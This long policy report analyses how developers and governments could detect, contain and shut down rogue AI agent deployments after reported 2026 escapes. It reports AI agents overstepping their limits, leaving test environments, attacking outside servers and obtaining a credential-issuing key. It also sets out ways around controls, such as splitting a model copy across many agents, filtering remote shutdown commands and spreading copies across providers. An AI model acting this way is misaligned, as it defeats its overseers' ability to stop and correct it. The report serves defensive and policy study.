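A delay of 11.6 days is long enough only if somebody notices the copying and stops it in that time. OpenAI's agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. If they had started copying a model then under this limit, the copy would have been 99% complete when the security alert came at 12:03 on 19 July. It would have finished at about 13:53, nearly four hours before responders began stopping the test runs. OpenAI's timeline lists no attempt to copy a model, so this only compares the two periods.

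| Time until somebody stops the transfer | Where the figure comes from | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | OpenAI's new targets: 30 minutes to send an alert, and 30 more for staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity | 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.4% |
| About 2 days | When OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff in July | Less than a fifth |
| 11.7 days | From renewed internet access on 8 July until responders began stopping the runs | All of it |
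| At least 6 months | An Anthropic incident from January 2026 that the company found in August | All of it, at least 15 times |

The one-hour figure is optimistic because it is measured only from when the monitoring system flags something. The two-day figure comes from a test OpenAI ran on its own incident after using that incident to improve the monitoring, so a different kind of misbehaviour might take longer to find. Anthropic's case shows how long detection can take when nobody is looking. It searched its transcripts in July but missed a whole set of them, and came across the January incident only while preparing material for METR. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the systems can do.

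The developer also has to act on alerts. No realistic speed limit makes up for letting a run continue after an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

The limit is easy to set badly. If it applied to each agent separately, 1,200 agents could each copy a piece of the model and finish in 14 minutes. Compressing the model also saves time. A 610-gigabyte version would take seven days to copy, and a 233-gigabyte version less than three.

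A cluster that serves customers can't work with such a low limit. If the earlier estimate for sixteen chips is scaled up, 100,000 busy chips could send out about 1.5 gigabytes of text per second. At that speed a terabyte takes 11 minutes to send, and a thief who kept to 1 megabyte per second would add less than 0.1% to the normal traffic. Tight limits therefore suit research clusters, which have less reason to send out large amounts of data. They don't stop a copy that stays inside from running on the developer's own chips, and only quotas, identities and approvals can prevent that.

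### Where graded security levels come from

The best-known security scale for AI models comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways an attacker could steal a model's weights (its parameters). They then set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

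1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and company insiders.
4. Routine operations by the world's most capable state hackers.
5. Those hackers' top-priority operations.

RAND grades its security measures by the strength of the attacker they are meant to stop, so a developer can match the cost of protection to the value of the model. Some measures are inexpensive, such as keeping all copies of the model on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Physical limits on the bandwidth between the model and the outside world are among the measures against the strongest attackers.

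RAND's scale fits rogue agents only partly. It deals with the theft of model parameters, so it covers a copy that ends up on somebody else's server. But an agent can attack outsiders from inside the cluster without stealing any parameters, so a developer could protect its parameters well and still have an incident like the one at Hugging Face. An agent is also hard to place at a single level. It resembles an insider because it starts with valid access, but OpenAI's agents also found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which one would expect from attackers higher up the scale.

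### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now varies the strictness of its internal protections by model and type of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, requires the strictest level for Astra, its most capable model at the time, and for all work related to hacking. Right after the incident, the company had paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume.

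Under the new network rules in the technical report of 26 August, high-risk work may have no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a service that supplies stored pages. Two independent layers of controls enforce this, so one failure isn't enough for an escape, and further controls are meant to stop a job from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI also moved all versions of the research model family into restricted storage, deleted the copies that researchers had been using and began replacing the encryption keys. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra adds that the company encrypts that model's checkpoints (the saved copies of its parameters), which means that a thief who copies one also needs the key to use it.

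By November the rules were stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access, and that the company has cut off entire clusters. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Training without live access would probably have prevented the flood of packages at RubyGems, which came from a training run. Models can still learn to use the web from stored pages, though presumably less well.

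These measures delayed OpenAI's work. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. The monitoring is permanent and takes about 20% as much computing power as the agents it watches, or roughly 2,000 chips for every 10,000 that run agents.

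### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had done most of its security work before the summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company started a security drive in April because its newest models had become attractive to thieves and its use of agents had outgrown its controls. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new features. Its clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, fewer people and programs have permanent access to the parameters, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. It also retired shared internal services, the type of weak point that OpenAI's agents used.

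None of this prevented the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July, because they began in a contractor's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic concedes that its security drive had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The limits a developer sets in its own clusters don't apply when it gives a contractor access to a model with reduced safeguards.

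Anthropic has since asked outside testers to accept conditions similar to its own. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the tester must check this before every evaluation. The keys for the model stay outside the environment, where the agent can't take them. Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, since agents stuck on impossible tasks are more likely to look for a way out. At Anthropic, a classifier now blocks any agent action that looks like an escape attempt and ends the task.

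Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found faulty settings that models had used, but no case where this compromised a system outside the test environment. This is only partly reassuring, because the search was automated, like the one in July that missed the January incident.

### Who has checked?

Nearly everything known about these changes comes from the companies that made them. Wijk and colleagues studied what OpenAI's agents did up to 13 July, before the new controls existed. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI's lawyers with the investigation, but that doesn't amount to certifying the rebuilt clusters. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's decisions from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it belongs to the same organisation. At the end of August, Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR of its incidents,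 not of these changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to the goal of preventing theft and sabotage of its models, but isn't evidence that it has succeeded.

Neither *Path to Astra* nor Anthropic's August post gives a level on RAND's scale, so outsiders can't easily compare the two companies. Outsiders also can't tell how many people have access to the parameters, or how much data could leave a cluster in a day before triggering an alarm. If the companies published rough figures for both, an attacker would learn little.

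The US government has published advice but no requirements. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, discarding infrastructure after one use, and sending any permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy a model or run it unmonitored, and to have independent auditors assess their controls.

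Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that some researchers doubt better security will be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are also changing how they train their models, partly for this reason. It is hard for an outsider to establish whether a model would misuse its access, but fairly easy to test access limits. An auditor could start an unregistered job, request a model with only one approval, or send a terabyte of meaningless data towards an outside server and time how long staff take to respond.

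## Can a rogue deployment be shut down once it is running?

To end a rogue deployment, someone has to stop every copy of the model it uses and keep the operator from starting another. OpenAI's task in July was close to the easiest case, because it owned the machines and held the logs, while an outsider would first have to work out whom to ask. Its responders began stopping the test runs within six hours of the alert on 19 July, but they overlooked one copy of the research models for ten days.

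The table lists who can act, roughly in the order a victim or official would try them. The times are rough estimates for the technical step alone, once someone has decided to take it.

| Who acts | What stops | What they must know | Time needed | Who else is affected | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A session or account | The session or account | Seconds to minutes | Other agents on the same account | Yes, routinely |
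| Compute provider | A rented machine | The machine or customer | Minutes | Anyone the customer serves from that machine | Yes, routinely |
| Data-centre operator | Network or power to a rack or hall | The rack or hall | Minutes to hours | Everyone on the same cable or circuit | Yes, mostly for faults and unpaid bills |
| Chip maker or licensing authority | The chip itself | The chip's identity | Seconds for a remote command, days or weeks for an expiring licence | Everyone who shares the chip | Only location checks, on some chips |

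### Ending an account or stopping a machine

When a model provider revokes an account's key, the agent's next call to the model returns an error. An agent needs a new call for every step, so it usually stops within seconds. Revoking the key doesn't undo what the agent has already done. For example, a program it started on another server keeps running, and someone it gave a stolen password to still has it. The operator may also have set up the agent to switch to a second provider when the first stops responding, as many honest companies do to guard against outages.

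A compute provider can suspend a rented machine within minutes. It should copy the machine's disk and memory first, because switching the machine off erases anything held only in memory, possibly including the agent's instructions. If the cloud firm copied the server in the shop owner's log, the copy might contain the key to the model account. The model provider could then close the account, so the operator couldn't use it to restart the loop elsewhere.

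Both steps are easy to undo, which matters because the suspicion may be wrong. If a canary search produces only a shortlist of accounts, the provider can slow them all down and ask the owners for an explanation.

### Cutting the network or the power

If the owner of the machines refuses to help, the owner of the building may still be able to act. Many companies own AI servers but rent the space, electricity and network connection from a landlord. The landlord can disconnect the network but leave the machines on, which cuts the agent off from the outside and preserves the evidence in memory. Cutting the power is more certain to stop the agent, but it destroys that evidence and stops everything else on the circuit. If 16 of the 10,000 chips in a hall run the rogue model, cutting power to the hall also interrupts the work of the other 9,984. An electricity company can't easily shut the machines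 down, because data centres have backup batteries and generators.

Data-centre landlords sometimes remove tenants. Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That much capacity can power tens of thousands of AI chips. A deployment of sixteen chips needs only about 20 kilowatts, so a landlord would have little reason to notice it unless somebody complained.

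### Can a chip prove where it is?

Most work on controls built into chips concerns smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The usual way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long a signal takes to travel.

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
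3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

A chip can delay its reply to seem farther from the server, but it can't seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. If the server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away and can't answer in less than 26 milliseconds. Putting another computer close to the server doesn't help a smuggler unless they extract the chip's key, because otherwise that computer still has to fetch the signature from the real chip.

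The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. Even so, a 1,000 km circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. That is enough to show that a chip isn't in China, but switching it off requires knowing which building it is in.

Knowing where chips are also doesn't show whose programs they are running, even if every chip is counted. This limit applies to the check that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, cited when defending his company's dealings with Megaspeed. He said that Nvidia had studied where the firm's chips were and "counted every one".

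### What Nvidia requires, and what Congress may add

Nvidia's location check began as optional software that estimates a chip's position from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). Nvidia planned it first for its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older ones, including the H100's generation. In 2026 it began using its market position to spread its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud firms in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, while other customers could still decline.

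At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use the tool. It will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for firms that refuse. For scale, Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped by then.

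The Chip Security Act would put a similar requirement into law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must show whether a chip has ended up somewhere it shouldn't be, and Commerce could choose between location signals, inspections and other methods. The inspections need only be "periodic". Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, reasonably points out that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice for this reason.

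The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's later requirement for neoclouds makes Foster's account more believable.

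Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the same pending defence package as the AI Overwatch Act. The committee's version would do little against most of the rogue agents of 2026. It covers chips abroad, not a developer's clusters in the United States, and the passage Rehman quotes requires a way to find a diverted chip but not a way to turn it off.

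### Licences that expire and commands to stop

Researchers have proposed chips that work only with a valid licence. In a typical design, the chip contains a counter and can verify a licensing authority's signature. The authority issues a signed licence for that one chip, covering perhaps 30 days of use. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically until its owner supplies a new one. The owner can load the licence from a file, so the chip needs no internet connection. The authority can stop a stolen chip by refusing to renew its licence.

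Stopping a chip by refusing to renew its licence is slow. If the authority decides at a random moment in a 30-day licence to stop a chip, the chip will run for another 15 days on average. Daily licences would reduce the average to 12 hours, but then any failure at the authority that lasted more than a day would stop every chip it licensed, including those in hospitals.

Remote disabling is faster than waiting for a licence to expire. The authority sends the chip a signed command, and the chip shuts down. However, an operator can block the command by routing all the AI servers' traffic through a machine that filters out such messages and passes on the agents' text. Blocking messages doesn't defeat an expiring licence, because a chip that receives no renewal eventually stops.

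Expiring licences and remote disabling for AI chips are still only designs. Nvidia denies that its location service contains a "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU*. But China's cybersecurity regulator has asked the company whether such features could give the United States secret access.

American companies also have reason to worry about remote disabling, because whoever steals the key can turn off every chip that obeys it. AI agents could steal such a key, since OpenAI's agents obtained a key for issuing credentials in July. If chips use expiring licences instead, a thief could keep renewing the licence of a rogue operator's chips indefinitely. Designers can require several organisations to sign each command and limit how many chips one command affects. These precautions make a malicious mass shutdown much harder, but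 they also slow down a legitimate one.

Disabling the chip may not add much. The authority has to know which chip to stop, and it will normally learn this from the cloud firm or the data centre. If they are willing to identify the chip, they can also stop the machine themselves. Disabling the chip is mainly useful against an owner who refuses to cooperate or a smuggler nobody can reach, and only if the authority already knows the chip's identity from sales records or an earlier location check.

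### Two bills on shutdown orders

No American law yet gives an official a power specifically for ordering developers to shut down dangerous models. Two House bills from July 2026 would create one. The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security and require companies to be able to carry out the order.

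| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of conduct | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, or loss of control |
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developed with computing worth more than $100 million |
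| Companies | Any developer of such a model | Those that offer the model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Developer's internal use | Covered | Excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" |
| Length of an order | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable | No limit set |
| Highest penalty | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |

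Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without first warning the developer if the danger is too urgent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) adds that the largest developers would have to hire independent auditors, who must report within 72 hours any model they consider an imminent catastrophic risk.

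Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. A government order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the government would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, so that a shutdown wouldn't destroy evidence that victims and investigators need.

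Supporters cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the AI Kill Switch Act, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Yet the bill might not cover the break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they escaped, and the definition of a covered incident excludes what happens in such tests. A court could decide that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of the test. The bill defines red-teaming as something that takes place in a controlled environment, which slightly supports that reading, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". The text on its sponsor's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, which may explain the gap. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment would close it.

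A duty to have an off switch also wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision in June to let the run continue. A government order could override such a decision, but only if the government knew about the run. DW objects that the bill would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate. The penalties partly address this objection. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is about fifteen times its daily revenue from the model, but the largest developers could afford to keep paying it for a while.

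### When the wrong model goes off

Stopping a whole model affects far more people than suspending an account, since thousands of companies may have built their work on the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could block a provisional order only if the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose its best model for up to 45 days before a judge examined the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company challenge an order immediately in the appeals court in Washington, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the company asked the Secretary to reconsider and nobody answered within five days, the request would count as refused.

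The bills reduce the damage to customers in different ways. A FRONTIER order can be limited to certain users or purposes, so the Secretary could, for example, forbid a developer to run hacking tests with a model but let its customers keep using it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, falling back to an earlier version of the model would keep many customers' systems running, though less well. Customers can also prepare by testing whether their software works with a second provider's model.

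If Congress passed both bills as written, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The other bill doesn't mention the FRONTIER Act, so Homeland Security apparently could not use its new power in the most urgent cases.

Neither bill is likely to pass in its current form. The FRONTIER Act has been pending in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New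 Congress* (2026).

### An order needs an address

A FRONTIER order has to name the developer and the model, and it takes effect when officials deliver it. On 13 July, Hugging Face could have told the government that AI agents had broken into its servers, but not whose agents they were. Nobody could have written a valid order until 20 July, when OpenAI's responders were already stopping the runs. For the flood of packages at RubyGems, it would have taken four months before anyone could write a valid order.

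The bill blocks some simple ways around an order. It extends the order to modified versions of the model and to new models trained mainly on the original's outputs. The order also binds anyone who knows of it and helps the developer keep running the model, which could include a cloud firm.

None of this works well against somebody who runs a stolen or open-weight model under a false name. That person isn't helping the developer, and the company that rents out the chips probably isn't either. Officials would have to identify the compute provider and use some other law, and if the machines are in Malaysia, they would have to persuade the authorities there to act under Malaysian law. Nvidia's location requirement could help a little, because it should give the Commerce Department better information on which foreign firms have which chips. The department would still need evidence linking the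 attack to one of those firms, such as a network address in a victim's log.

A rogue deployment is harder to shut down when it runs as several copies. Suppose ten cloud firms in different countries each host one copy, and each firm independently has a 90% chance of finding and stopping it on the day of the warning. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A surviving copy can send a one-terabyte model to a new server in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection. The firms therefore have to act almost simultaneously, because the operator has time to move the deployment if they are warned one by one. To stop a copy on a privately owned computer, the police would have to find and seize the computer.

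### RAND's last resorts

If copies of a rogue AI had spread across the world and threatened people on a large scale, a government might consider more drastic steps. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States could in theory carry out quickly and alone.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Data centres might survive, since a windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold. The power grid probably would not survive, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

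Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve shut their servers down, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. The large network operators could also stop announcing routes to each other, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but over 1,000 exchange points and many private connections would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

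The last option is to release other software that would either use up the computing power the rogue deployment needs or find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that such software could itself get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI system that has already spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is most important, and governments need to plan together before one happens. His analysis is preliminary, and it deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better whenever officials can identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies mostly to cases where tracing has failed or the copies are too numerous to trace.

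Governments have little practice even with the smaller cases. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The casualty and damage figures in the two bills would be a start, though officials may not know in the first hours how large the damage will be. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, participants played senior American officials during a massive cyberattack. They had to advise the president for about a week of game time before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies attribution as a key need in deciding how to respond internationally.
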